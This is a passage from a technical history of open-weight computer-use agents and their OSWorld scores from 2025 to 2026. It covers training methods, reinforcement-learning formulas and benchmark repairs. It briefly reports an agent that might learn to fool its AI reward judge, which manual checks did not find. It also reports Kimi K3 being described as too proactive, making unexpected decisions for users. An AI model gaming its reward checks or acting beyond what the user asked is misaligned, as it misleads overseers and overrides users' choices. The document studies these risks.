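The team trained several versions of a small model based on Qwen2-VL-7B to find out which parts of the method affected performance. Some of these tests compared three answer formats: the action alone, a thought and an action, or a description of the screen followed by both.

| Comparison | OSWorld score |
| --- | --- |
| 7,000 Ubuntu recordings, or 10,000 plus 17,000 from Windows and macOS | 9.8% or 18.5% |
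| Shorter reasoning in the style of Aguvis, or reasoning that reflects on errors | 11.5% or 15.3% |
| Training on thought and action only, or on a mix of all three formats | 13.1% or 18.5% |
| Answering with the action alone, or with a thought first | 16.9% or 18.5% |
| Describing the screen first, or going straight to the thought | 17.6% or 18.5% |

The last two differences are too small to mean much, since OpenCUA-7B's three official runs at 15 steps ranged from 23.1% to 26.2% and a gap of one or two points could easily be chance. The effects of more data and mixed formats are harder to attribute to chance, and the evidence for a gain from reflective reasoning is stronger than for the last two differences but weaker than for data and formats.

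The first comparison adds 3,000 Ubuntu recordings along with 17,000 from other systems, so it doesn't isolate the value of the latter. A separate test does this better because it uses no Ubuntu recordings. Increasing the Windows and macOS recordings from 3,000 to 14,000 raised the average score across three benchmarks by 125%, and the OSWorld score rose too. Evidently much of what a model learns on one operating system is useful on another.

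The recordings seem to have helped mainly by teaching the model to carry out a task from start to finish, rather than by making it better at locating items on the screen. On the ScreenSpot Pro grounding test, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 39.4% and the small OpenCUA model scored only 23.7%. But on OSWorld at 100 steps, the Qwen model finished 3.9% of the tasks and the OpenCUA model finished 23.1%.

The agents were still unreliable. OpenCUA-72B finished 45.0% of tasks in an average run, but 53% at least once in three runs. The small model finished 20.1% in one run and 38.6% at least once in 16 runs, even with the randomness in its answers switched off. Little changed between those runs except details such as the date. In some runs it reopened a closed browser tab with a keyboard shortcut, and in others it took a longer route through the history menu. Sometimes it completed every step except clicking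 "Save".

Other failures came from gaps in knowledge or precision. One agent did not know the spreadsheet function VLOOKUP, and another filled in blank cells one at a time because it did not know the bulk command. Agents often selected too much text when they had to turn the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript. Some still repeated a failed click until they ran out of steps, and others kept working after completing the task and spoiled the result.

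### Repairing OSWorld

By mid-2025, these agents were hard to compare because OSWorld had deteriorated. XLANG Lab had spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before launch, but companies testing agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, still reported many problems. About ten people spent roughly two months working through the reports.

Some tasks had broken because websites had blocked the agents as robots or redesigned their pages, and speedtest.net had removed the export feature that one task needed. Other tasks sometimes failed before the agent had done anything. In one, the agent has to paste a picture at the cursor in a document, and the set-up script presses the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If the word processor hadn't finished loading, the cursor didn't reach that line.

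Some checks also rejected good work. One task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. An agent could reasonably change that line's spacing or leave it alone, and both should count. Another task, changing the background of the code editor VS Code, was marked impossible, but agents found an extension that could do it.

Besides loosening such checks, the team made the set-up scripts wait for programs to open. It replaced some heavily protected websites with similar ones, for example replacing the ticket seller SeatGeek with Ticketek. Booking tasks now use dates at least eight months ahead instead of four. The team has also labelled the tasks most likely to break again.

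XLANG Lab found that scores could depend on the speed of the computer running the test, presumably because slow programs disrupted both the set-up and the agent's timing. The lab followed WindowsAgentArena's example and moved testing to the cloud. It uses Amazon's service, where it can run up to 50 virtual machines at once and finish a full test in under an hour.

On 28 July 2025, XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified with new results for a range of models. All of them were tested with the same tasks, checks, kind of machine and choice of step budgets, so differences in their scores were much less likely to come from how they were tested than differences between developers' own scores. To get a verified score, developers must now let XLANG Lab run their agent or, if the lab trusts them, submit full records of their runs.

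These are the main results at 100 steps from the July rerun:

| Model | Could anyone download it? | Official score | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 41.4% | 1 |
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro (July version) | No | 40.0% | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 35.6% | 1 |
| OpenCUA-32B | Yes, after the rerun | 34.8% | 3 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | No | 30.5% | 2 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Yes | 27.4% | 2 |
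| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | Yes | 27.1% | 1 |
| OpenCUA-7B | Yes, after the rerun | 26.6% | 3 |
| OpenAI o3 | No | 23.0% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Yes | 5.0% | 1 |

OpenCUA-32B beat computer-use-preview, the specialist model that OpenAI sold to developers for operating computers, by 4.3 points. That lead is several times the variation between runs, and OpenCUA-32B was also ahead at 15 and 50 steps. It was still well behind Claude Sonnet 4.

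The comparison isn't perfectly neutral, because XLANG Lab built both OpenCUA and the benchmark. It also wrote much of the harness code for its competitors, sometimes from the companies' public examples, and it knew its own model best. But it publishes the code and the records of the runs, so others can check for unfair treatment.

OpenCUA-72B followed in October, averaging 45.0% over three runs, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's best official score of 43.9% at 50 steps. The improvement over the 32B model came from more recordings and more computing power as well as its larger size. About 8,000 of the recordings came from a composite agent rather than people. In that agent, OpenAI's o3 planned and an open-weight model called Jedi found the targets, and the pair had scored 51.0% in the July rerun. By the time OpenCUA-72B came out, Anthropic had replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5,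 which scored 62.9% in its official run that month.

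## August 2025 to January 2026: training on the agent's own attempts

OpenCUA-72B reached 45.0% on OSWorld mainly by imitating people. By the time it appeared, several other teams were training agents on the agents' own attempts on live machines, with a script or another model marking each attempt as a success or failure. In January 2026 this approach produced an open-weight model that finished 56.7% of the tasks.

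### Why recordings were not enough

Collections like AgentNet take a lot of human work, and *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls manual annotation prohibitively laborious for complex tasks. A team can instead train a model on recordings of a stronger model at work, but the trained model is then unlikely to do much better than the one it copies.

Adding more recordings of careful people doesn't teach a model to recover from its own mistakes. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), on ByteDance's successor to UI-TARS, calls it inefficient to correct failed attempts afterwards, as annotators had done for the first UI-TARS. For UI-TARS-2, annotators watched the model work on a live virtual machine and accepted or replaced each action as the model proposed it. These recordings covered situations the model itself got into, but a person still had to review every step.

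Reinforcement learning doesn't need a person to demonstrate the task. The model tries it, receives a reward that depends on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Mano, an agent from the Chinese company Mininglamp, gives some idea of how much it helps to train on a live machine. In *Mano Technical Report*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which scored 25.1% in their tests, and raised it to 32.7% by imitation. They then applied reinforcement learning to stored recordings, rewarding the model when its answer matched the recorded step, and gained one point. Training the model on its own attempts in live browsers and Ubuntu machines added another 7.9 points, bringing the score to 41.6%. The comparison is imperfect because the model had already learned most of what it could from the stored recordings.

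### How eight attempts become one update

Training needs a large set of tasks, each with a starting state and a way to check the result. For each task, the system runs the current model on several identical virtual machines at once. The model's output is partly random, so the attempts differ. One may go through the menus, another may use a keyboard shortcut, and a third may click the wrong button and end up on the wrong screen. When an attempt ends, the check returns a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

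The training program then has to decide which attempts to encourage. Most of these teams used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek that compares each attempt with the others at the same task. If R₁, R₂, …, R_G are the rewards of G attempts, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where mean(R) is the average reward in the group and std(R) is the standard deviation.

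Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. A success counts three times as much as a failure, and the eight advantages add up to zero. If six attempts had succeeded, each success would get only 0.58 and each failure −1.73. The model therefore learns most from rare successes on hard tasks and rare failures on easy ones.

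Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. For an action a in situation s, let ρ = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s), where π is the model in training and π_old is the version that made the attempt. Training increases the average of

min(ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ)

where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, an action from a successful attempt earns no further credit once it has become 20% more likely, which prevents a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much. Most versions also subtract a penalty when the model moves far from a frozen reference copy.

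This is a crude way to assign credit. In a failed attempt of 30 steps, 29 sensible actions may get the same −0.58 as the one that caused the failure. Over many attempts the errors tend to cancel, because sensible actions also appear in successful attempts, where they get 1.73. But *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) notes that collecting whole attempts and working out which steps deserve credit both take more resources as tasks lengthen.

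The teams varied the formula. Lai and colleagues averaged over all the steps in a group instead of over the attempts, so long attempts weigh more. If the two successes took 10 steps each and the six failures took 30 each, only 20 of the 200 steps would have a reward of 1. The mean would fall to 0.10, and the advantages would become 3.0 and −0.33. For UI-TARS-2, ByteDance used an older method, proximal policy optimization, in which a second model predicts the reward from the current situation and the program compares the outcome with that prediction. In the company's preliminary tests, this method gave higher and steadier rewards than GRPO. However, the second model had to be trained separately first, because its early predictions often ran opposite to the real rewards.

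### Slow machines, stale data and missing rewards

An attempt at a realistic desktop task takes dozens of steps and can last tens of minutes. *Efficient Multi-turn RL for GUI Agents via Decoupled Training* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects conventional training, which collects a batch of attempts, updates the model and then starts the next batch. The virtual machines were busy only 12.2% of the time and the graphics processors 29.6%. Machines that finished early waited for the slowest one, and then all of them waited for the update.

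The DART system starts a new attempt as soon as a machine is free. It runs several copies of the model and updates them in turn, so that some are always available to choose the next action. With these changes, the virtual machines were busy 67.7% of the time and the processors 46.7%, and training went through 43.6 actions a minute instead of 22.6.

The other teams also had to run far more machines than a benchmark needs. Lai and colleagues found that OSWorld's virtual machines used a lot of processing power, froze and lost their network connections when many ran together. The team rebuilt the set-up to support several thousand at once. ByteDance also used several thousand. It began each training update as soon as enough attempts had finished, and kept the unfinished ones for later.

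When attempts are collected continuously, the training program may update the model several times during a long attempt, so the finished attempt partly reflects an older model's behaviour. In DART, the copies that made the attempts also used a different numerical precision from the copy being trained, so they gave slightly different probabilities to the same action. Li and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to actions that were more probable under the training copy than under the copy that took them, up to a cap. Success on the practice tasks then stayed around 70%, whereas without the correction it rose to 55% and fell to almost zero after about 60 updates. Lai and colleagues dealt with outdated attempts more simply, by storing only a few attempts and promptly sending each new version of the model to the machines.

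Rewards can also be missing. When all eight attempts at a task fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from perhaps an hour or more of machine time. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, this happens in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸). Li and colleagues stored successful attempts at difficult tasks and added one to any group in which every attempt failed. On 22 tasks the model had never solved, its success rate rose to 46%. They also made fewer attempts at tasks the model solved more than 60% of the time and set each task's step limit from the longest success so far.

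Lai and colleagues ran into another form of the problem. After several hundred updates, their agent's attempts became too similar, so it rarely found a new solution and its score stopped rising. They paused reinforcement learning, trained the model to imitate a random selection of its past successes, and then resumed. With Qwen2.5-14B, the OSWorld score was 31.9% after initial imitation training and 42.0% after the first round of reinforcement learning. The imitation training during the pause left it almost unchanged at 41.5%, and the second round of reinforcement learning raised it to 45.8%. Loss of variety may not be a general problem, since the actions of UI-TARS-2 often became more varied during training.

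### Who decides whether an attempt succeeded

The simplest source of rewards is the benchmark itself. Li and colleagues trained DART-GUI-7B on 203 of OSWorld's own tasks and used OSWorld's checks as the reward. The model scored 42.1% in their tests and 40.5% officially, both with a budget of 30 steps, while its base model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, officially scored 27.4% with 100 steps. But DART-GUI-7B had trained on more than half of the test's tasks, and the overall score doesn't separate those tasks from the rest. *ARPO* (2025), an earlier attempt to train an agent with GRPO, reported strong gains on the kinds of task used in training and hardly any on others. DART-GUI-7B's official score may therefore be a poor measure of how well it handles new tasks.

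To avoid this, a team needs its own tasks and its own way to check them. Lai and colleagues manually collected tasks with checking functions and expanded the set to about 8,000. Closed models supplied the first attempts for the imitation stage, and the team then used some of the tasks for reinforcement learning.

*Mobile-Agent-v3* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Tongyi Lab built GUI-Owl from Qwen2.5-VL and let it produce much of its own training data, with other models as judges. One judge labelled every step as good, neutral or harmful. Another assessed the whole attempt twice, once from text alone and once with the screenshots, and a final verdict combined the two. When a task was too hard, the system wrote hints from successful attempts and let the agent try again. GUI-Owl-7B scored 29.4% in the lab's own tests, and a version with further reinforcement learning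 scored 34.9%. In official results, the 7B model scored 32.1% with a limit of only 15 steps, well above OpenCUA-7B with the same limit.

ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 mostly on browser tasks. A program wrote some of them as questions, using facts from Wikipedia and removing details that would give the answer away. One question asks which record label signed a band, and describes the band only by its members' home towns and its lineup changes. Because the answers to these questions are known, a language model can check the agent's answers against them. Practical tasks on 690 websites had no reference answers, so ByteDance had UI-TARS-2 itself judge each attempt from the written history and the last five screenshots.

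This setup could let the agent learn to fool the judge, which did accept a fairly large number of failed attempts. On 300 human-labelled attempts, the judge had an F1 score of 83.8 out of 100, a measure that falls when it passes failures or misses successes. Manual inspection nevertheless found no substantial sign that the agent had learned to fool it. ByteDance suggests that failed attempts still contain many correct steps, so rewarding them by mistake does less harm than expected. Reinforcement learning raised the OSWorld score from 43.0% to 47.5%, although few of the training tasks involved the desktop. This is better evidence than DART's that practice can carry over to other tasks. A later version of UI-TARS-2 has an official score of 53.1%.

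### Which of these models anyone could download

The table gives official results, except that the EvoCUA scores come from its developers' paper.

| Model | Base model | OSWorld-Verified score | Weights released? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GUI-Owl-7B (August 2025) | Qwen2.5-VL | 32.1% at 15 steps | Yes |
| AutoGLM-OS-9B (August 2025) | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 48.0%, coding actions allowed | No release announced with the code |
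| DART-GUI-7B (September 2025) | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 40.5% at 30 steps | Promised |
| UI-TARS-2 (September 2025) | Seed 1.6 | 53.1% at 100 steps | No |
| Mano-72B (September 2025) | Not stated for this size | 53.9% at 100 steps | No |
| EvoCUA-8B (January 2026) | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 46.1% at 50 steps | Yes |
| EvoCUA-32B (January 2026) | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 56.7% at 50 steps | Yes |

AutoGLM-OS-9B, the agent from *ComputerRL*, doesn't belong in the open-weight series because Lai and colleagues published their code and a new benchmark but not the trained model. It also had an advantage over the other agents because it could call ready-made functions for each application as well as click and type. When Lai and colleagues gave these functions to GPT-4o without training it, its score rose from 11.2% to 26.2%. A version of AutoGLM-OS that started from a text-only model scored 47.3%, less than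 a point below the version that could process images. AutoGLM-OS-9B's score of 48.0% is a valid result for software automation but little evidence of how well it can operate a screen.

DART-GUI-7B would have led the series for a few weeks at most, since OpenCUA-72B overtook it in October. UI-TARS-2 and Mano-72B scored higher than any open-weight model of the time, but *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists UI-TARS-2 as closed, and Li and colleagues class the smaller Mano-7B as closed too. So although reinforcement learning had produced the best specialist agents by autumn 2025, the best one that people could download until EvoCUA was still OpenCUA-72B, which had learned by imitation.

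### EvoCUA: tasks that come with their own checkers

EvoCUA comes from the Chinese delivery company Meituan and several universities. Its main versions start from Qwen3-VL, the open-weight successor to Qwen2.5-VL that Alibaba released in late 2025. Qwen3-VL was already a far better computer-use agent than its predecessor. Xue and colleagues list its OSWorld scores with 100 steps as 30.6% for the 8B "Thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, 41.0% for the 32B version and 38.1% for the largest version, at 235B. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had an official score of 3.9%.

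The Meituan team started with too few tasks. A language model can easily write instructions, but some will be impossible to carry out, and none comes with a reliable way to check whether the agent succeeded. The team therefore had a vision-language model write each instruction together with a program that grades the agent's attempt.

The process starts from a list of applications and the basic skills each requires. Financial analysis in a spreadsheet, for example, requires writing formulas, sorting data and making charts. The system combines these skills with an imagined user, such as a teacher preparing slides, and with files for that user to work on. It generates some files from templates with varying names, prices and dates, and takes images, audio and slides from the internet so that the material isn't too tidy.

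The model then writes the instruction, a correct version of the finished file and the checking code. The system immediately runs the code on a virtual machine and returns any errors to the model, which revises its work until the check runs properly. Next, an existing agent attempts the task. If the new check and a separate judge model often give different verdicts, a person reviews the task. The team kept tens of thousands of tasks that passed these tests.

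Unlike DART, EvoCUA filters its training data to keep OSWorld tasks out. It removes tasks that mean the same as a benchmark task, tasks in some categories that begin from identical settings, and tasks whose answers or checks overlap with OSWorld's. This is a sensible precaution, but the two sets are still not independent, because the generated tasks use the same file format as OSWorld's and cover similar kinds of office and desktop software. EvoCUA therefore trained on tasks like the benchmark's, even if it never saw the benchmark tasks themselves. OSWorld results don't measure how well EvoCUA-8B does on less familiar tasks.

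To run the tasks, Meituan built a system that can sustain more than 100,000 virtual machines at once and start tens of thousands within a minute. The work also included dealing with mundane faults in ordinary virtual machines, where an agent that tried to type "<" could get ">" and missing fonts changed the layout of documents. With either fault, the agent would have been penalized for correct actions.

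### Keeping the successes and learning from the errors

Training began with only about 1,000 attempts, produced with models such as Qwen3-VL and OpenCUA. From these, the model learned its full set of actions and some habits, such as restating the goal at the start and checking the result before declaring a task finished. Xue and colleagues found that more imitation at this stage gave better results at first but made the model harder to improve later.

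The team then had the model attempt the generated tasks and trained it on the successful attempts. The system started with a few attempts per task and made more only if the success rate was too low, so most of the effort went to tasks the model could sometimes solve. Before training, another model removed unnecessary steps from each successful attempt, because an agent can wander for ten steps and still finish, and a model trained on such attempts learns to wander too. Without strict filtering, agents began clicking the same point repeatedly.

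The model learns nothing about its failures from filtered successes. To train on failures as well, the team paired each failed attempt with a successful one at the same or an equivalent task. The system looked for the first step where the screens were still equivalent but the actions differed, and treated it as the point where the failed attempt went wrong. That step isn't always the mistake, since the failed attempt may have taken an equally good route there and gone wrong later.

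Each such step gave two training pairs for direct preference optimization, the method ByteDance had used in the last stage of training UI-TARS. In the first pair, the model learned to prefer the successful action to the one it had taken. In the second, which used the screen after the mistake, it learned to prefer an answer that noticed the unexpected result and planned a way back over one that carried on. Annotators had written very similar corrections by hand for the first UI-TARS, but Meituan's system produced them automatically.

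The model makes its attempts on live machines but learns from them afterwards, in separate rounds, without the group-relative update from the DART example. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) classifies this kind of preference training as offline reinforcement learning.

### Which parts of EvoCUA mattered

Xue and colleagues measured the gain from each stage over the previous one, in percentage points on OSWorld, for two base models.

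| Stage | From Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | From OpenCUA-72B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuller set of actions | 4.8 | Already had them |
| Short imitation stage | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Training on filtered successes | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Preference training on errors | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Second round of the last two | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The largest single gain came from letting the agent press and release keys separately, so that it could hold down Shift while clicking to select a range of cells. Without actions like this, some spreadsheet tasks are practically impossible however well the agent reasons. The three stages that use the model's own attempts raised Qwen3-VL's score by 8.2 points, about half of its total improvement, and OpenCUA's by 8.5 points.

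Scores vary so much between runs that a gain of two or three points would be weak evidence on its own. But the stages gave nearly the same gains on two base models from different teams, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Because the team added the stages in a fixed order, the table can't show what each would contribute without the others.

Training on more attempts raised scores, with diminishing returns. In a separate test that used only filtered successes from OpenCUA-72B, 20,000 training samples raised the score by 2.6 points, 226,000 by 6.8 and a million by 8.1. The last increase more than quadrupled the data but added only 1.3 points. Xue and colleagues attribute this partly to noise in the data, which does more harm as the model improves, and partly to outdated attempts from earlier versions of the model.

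The trained agent also benefited more from extra steps. Raising the limit from 15 steps to 50 improved EvoCUA-32B's score by 16.3 points, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B had gained only 0.6 points between 15 steps and 100. EvoCUA-32B's gains slowed beyond 50 steps, probably because few of the training attempts had run that long. The model quickly learned to recognize impossible tasks, but it stopped too early when trained on too many examples of declared success and didn't stop at all when trained on too few.

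EvoCUA-32B did worse than its base model on some other tests. It scored 49.8% on the ScreenSpot Pro grounding test, down from 57.1%, and 68.1% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, down from 78.1%. Xue and colleagues attribute this mainly to the general training data they mixed in, which lacked the kind of written reasoning Qwen3-VL had been trained on. The version built on OpenCUA-72B, for which they had chosen that data, showed no such general decline. The drop on ScreenSpot Pro is still striking, because the agent finished many more tasks despite getting worse at locating things on the screen.

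Learning from attempts was also expensive. The project used more than a million hours of processor time across over a thousand experiments. Even at a dollar an hour, that would come to a million dollars, about thirty times what AgentNet cost to record. Automatic attempts require fewer annotators and can keep increasing after the supply of willing annotators runs out, but only a well-funded team can produce them on this scale. Others can download the trained models. EvoCUA-8B scored about the same as OpenCUA-72B with a ninth of the parameters, and EvoCUA-32B was 1.4 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 when both had 50 steps.

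Xue and colleagues had only begun to test reinforcement learning with continuous updates. They found that GRPO fitted their agent poorly when they trained on the final step's record of an attempt, because that record contains only the five most recent screenshots and reduces earlier steps to text. They tried training on every step separately and dividing the attempt's advantage by its number of steps. With the advantage of 1.73 from the earlier example, each action in a 10-step success would get 0.17 and each action in a 20-step success only 0.09, which favours shorter solutions. In a trial on OpenCUA-32B, this worked clearly better than the GRPO version but required many more updates and therefore much more compute.

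## 2026: open-weight models pass the human rate on OSWorld

EvoCUA-32B, which was trained specifically to operate computers, held the best official score for an open-weight model for less than four weeks. On 31 January 2026, XLANG Lab recorded a higher score, 63.3%, for Kimi K2.5, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Over the rest of the year, the lead alternated between large general models and small specialised ones.

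### General models catch up with the specialists

In Yutori's copy of the leaderboard, Kimi K2.5's score comes from a single run with 100 steps. It was 0.4 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score, a difference of one or two tasks, so the two were roughly level. Kimi K2.5 led EvoCUA-32B by 6.6 points, but part of that lead probably comes from its larger step budget. EvoCUA had only 50 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.8 points when its budget rose from 50 steps to 100.

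Moonshot AI had improved quickly. Its small vision-language model Kimi-VL-A3B had scored 10.3% in XLANG Lab's July 2025 rerun. The company had also made the Ubuntu recordings for OpenCUA, so it already had experience with desktop training data.

Like most of the specialists, Kimi K2.5 got its official score by working from screenshots alone, without using the accessibility tree or writing code to do the task. A general model can do this if it processes images and text in the same network. According to the model card for the company's later model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a vision encoder with 401 million parameters converts each image into a form the rest of the model can use. The whole model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many. It therefore plans a task from a screenshot with almost all the same network that it uses to write a program or summarize a contract, so any improvement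 in planning can help with all three.

For a while, specialised models seemed likely to fall behind. In March, Alibaba's Tongyi Lab got an official score of 55.4% with GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, slightly below EvoCUA-32B with the same 50-step limit. Working on its own, the new model still scored 16.5 points more than the lab's composite agent built around the previous 32B model, which had scored 38.9% with that limit in September 2025.

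Kimi K2.6 followed in April with 73.1%, nearly ten points more than Kimi K2.5 had scored under the same conditions 11 weeks earlier. gentic.news' *Kimi K2.6* gives its size as a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time, and describes it as built for long coding jobs. On the same day, Holo3-35B-A3B, a much smaller specialist model from the Paris firm H Company, appeared on the leaderboard with 80.4%.

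### What "35B-A3B" means

The numbers in the model's name mean that it has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. Such models are called mixtures of experts. Many of their layers contain a large number of small networks, the experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token. A dense model instead uses all its parameters for every token.

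Let x be the list of numbers that represents a token when it reaches such a layer. In outline, the layer computes

y = S(x) + Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the experts i that the router has picked

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ is the weight the router gives it, and S(x) is the output of any shared experts that process every token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in a layer, and its router picks 16 of them, or 1.8%. The share of active parameters is higher, at 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion or 3.7%, because some parts of the model, including the shared experts, work on every token.

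The main saving is in computation. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so Holo3-35B-A3B needs about 6 billion operations per token, Kimi K2.6 about 64 billion and Kimi K3 about 208 billion. This matters for a computer-use agent because it processes a new screenshot and writes an answer at every step, up to 100 times in one task. The amount of computation also affects the price. At launch, H Company charged about $1.80 per million output tokens for Holo3-35B-A3B, while Moonshot AI charged $15 for Kimi K3.

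Memory use doesn't fall in the same way, because the router may pick any expert for the next token, so all of them have to be in memory. At 16 bits per parameter, 35 billion parameters take up 70 gigabytes, and at 4 bits about 18. H Company offers compressed builds of Holo3.1 35B, a later model in the series, for a Mac with 36 gigabytes of memory. The Chinese journalist 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, puts the weights of Kimi K3's successor, which is the same size as K3, at about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Anyone may download such a model, but few people own a machine that could run it. For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI recommends linking at least 64 specialised processors.

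OpenCUA-A3B, an earlier computer-use agent, has about as few active parameters as Holo3 and so uses about the same amount of computation per token. In XLANG Lab's rerun of July 2025, it scored 19.9% with 50 steps and 17.7% with 100. Nine months later, Holo3 finished four times as many tasks. Model size can't explain the difference, so it must come from the base model and the training.

### Holo3 and its generated companies

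H Company released Holo3 on 31 March 2026. H Company's *Holo3* (2026) describes two versions, both built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. Anyone could download the 35B-A3B version under the Apache 2.0 licence. The company sold access to the larger 122B-A10B version and did not announce a release of its weights.

The training combined imitation and reinforcement learning, as EvoCUA's had. H Company used both human-written and generated instructions to produce examples of how to navigate particular scenarios. A program then varied and extended the scenarios so that the training would also cover unexpected situations. The company filtered all the resulting samples and used them for reinforcement learning.

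More unusually, H Company did some of this training in programs that were themselves generated. For EvoCUA, Meituan had generated tasks, files and checking code, but the agent used them in existing programs. H Company gave AI coding agents the specification of a scenario, and they wrote complete websites from scratch, such as an online shop, a customer database and an email inbox. The coding agents also produced tasks of varying difficulty for these sites, with scripts to verify the results, and the company tested each task from start to finish.

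The software that companies run on is full of private data, requires logins, and is difficult to restore after an agent has made unwanted changes. A generated copy avoids these problems. It also makes the agent's work easy to check, because whoever wrote the copy knows where it stores everything.

H Company describes one task of this sort from its own test suite. The agent has to find equipment prices in a PDF, compare them with each employee's remaining budget, and send everyone a personal email approving or rejecting the request. Suppose a laptop costs $1,200 and one employee has $900 left. A script can compare the two figures and check the outbox for a rejection to that employee. But the agent has to keep track of three systems and a list of people, and misreading one number can make it send the wrong email.

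The test suite has 486 tasks covering online shopping, business software, collaboration, and work across several applications. H Company reports that Holo3 beat its competitors on single-application tasks but makes no such claim about multi-application tasks. The company built both the training environments and the test to resemble the same kind of business software, so even the good results may not carry over to a real company's systems. H Company describes Holo3 as good with known interfaces and names new, custom business software as the next problem to solve.

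OSWorld is a better test of the method in this respect, since another team wrote it and it uses ordinary desktop programs. H Company reported 77.8% for Holo3-35B-A3B and 78.85% for the 122B version. The larger model is three and a half times the size but finished only about four more tasks, which is within the variation between runs. The company credits the improvement over the Qwen3.5 base models to its training, and says the models' ability to locate things on the screen stayed the same. This matches the results for OpenCUA and EvoCUA, which both became much better at finishing tasks without becoming better at locating things on the screen.

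Holo3 also trained in environments other than the generated websites, and H Company, unlike Meituan, did not report the gain from each part of the training, so it is unclear how much the websites contributed. In its announcement, the company also did not mention a filter like EvoCUA's to keep OSWorld's tasks out of the training data.

### Which model passed the human rate first

The people Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 completed 72.36% of OSWorld's tasks. Two open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and Holo3-35B-A3B, passed that rate in XLANG Lab's official results, in entries dated 20 April 2026. Holo3 probably passed it first, because H Company had published the model's weights and its own score of 77.8% three weeks earlier, and the official test confirmed that the model was above the human rate.

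Holo3's margin over the human rate was also much safer. Its official score of 80.4% is the average of two runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the weaker run scored about 78 or 79%. Kimi K2.6 had a single run, and its lead of 0.7 points amounts to fewer than three tasks, so slightly worse luck would have put it just below the human rate.

Composite agents built on closed models had passed the human rate earlier. In December 2025, Simular's Agent S3, which used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, scored 72.6% by making ten attempts at each task and choosing among them. It could also write code to do parts of a task. Among closed models working alone from screenshots, the best official score before 20 April was 72.1%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, about one task short of the human rate. This doesn't prove that an open-weight model passed the human rate before any closed model working alone,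 because the official list is far from complete. For example, it has no entries for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the closed models H Company used in its cost comparison with Holo3.

In June, the Chinese company MiniMax got an official 75.2% with MiniMax M3, another general model, two points above Kimi K2.6 and five below Holo3. By the middle of the year, three open-weight models had passed the human rate, and the highest-scoring of them, Holo3, was small enough to run on a good laptop.

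### Scores that developers measured themselves

The highest open-weight score of 2026 is Kimi K3's 84.8% on OSWorld-Verified, an unofficial result from the model card released with the weights. The card also lists Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading public model, at 85.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0%. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July, but the results table in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), did not include OSWorld.

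A gap of 0.2 points amounts to less than one task, so by these figures Kimi K3 was level with the best closed model. The gap is wider on OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor. Moonshot AI used the model's highest reasoning effort setting but doesn't state the step budget, the number of runs or the harness for OSWorld.

Kimi K3's score may depend more than usual on the harness, the software that runs the model. Moonshot AI warns that the model's output can become highly unstable if the harness doesn't return all of the model's earlier reasoning at each step. Many computer-use harnesses, including EvoCUA's, discard or shorten old material to save space. Another team using a harness that also cut the reasoning might get a much lower score, even if Moonshot AI measured its own correctly.

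Moonshot AI also admits that Kimi K3 can be too proactive and may make unexpected decisions for the user when a request is ambiguous or a small problem comes up. OSWorld's checks would seldom penalise this.

Two more results followed in the autumn. *OSWorld-Verified*, a page on the score-collecting site LLM Reference, lists 82.2% for Nex-N2.5-Pro, which its developer, Nex-AGI, measured with its own harness. Nex-AGI had said it would publish the harness but had not done so by 17 October, so nobody else could repeat the test exactly. LLM Reference also lists 82.0% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, dated 9 October, but doesn't record the harness or who ran the test, so the score is too uncertain to include in the series.

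The history of Qwen2.5-VL is a reason to be careful with scores like these, since its official result was little more than half of what Alibaba had reported. But three models from 2026 have both kinds of score, and they agree fairly well:
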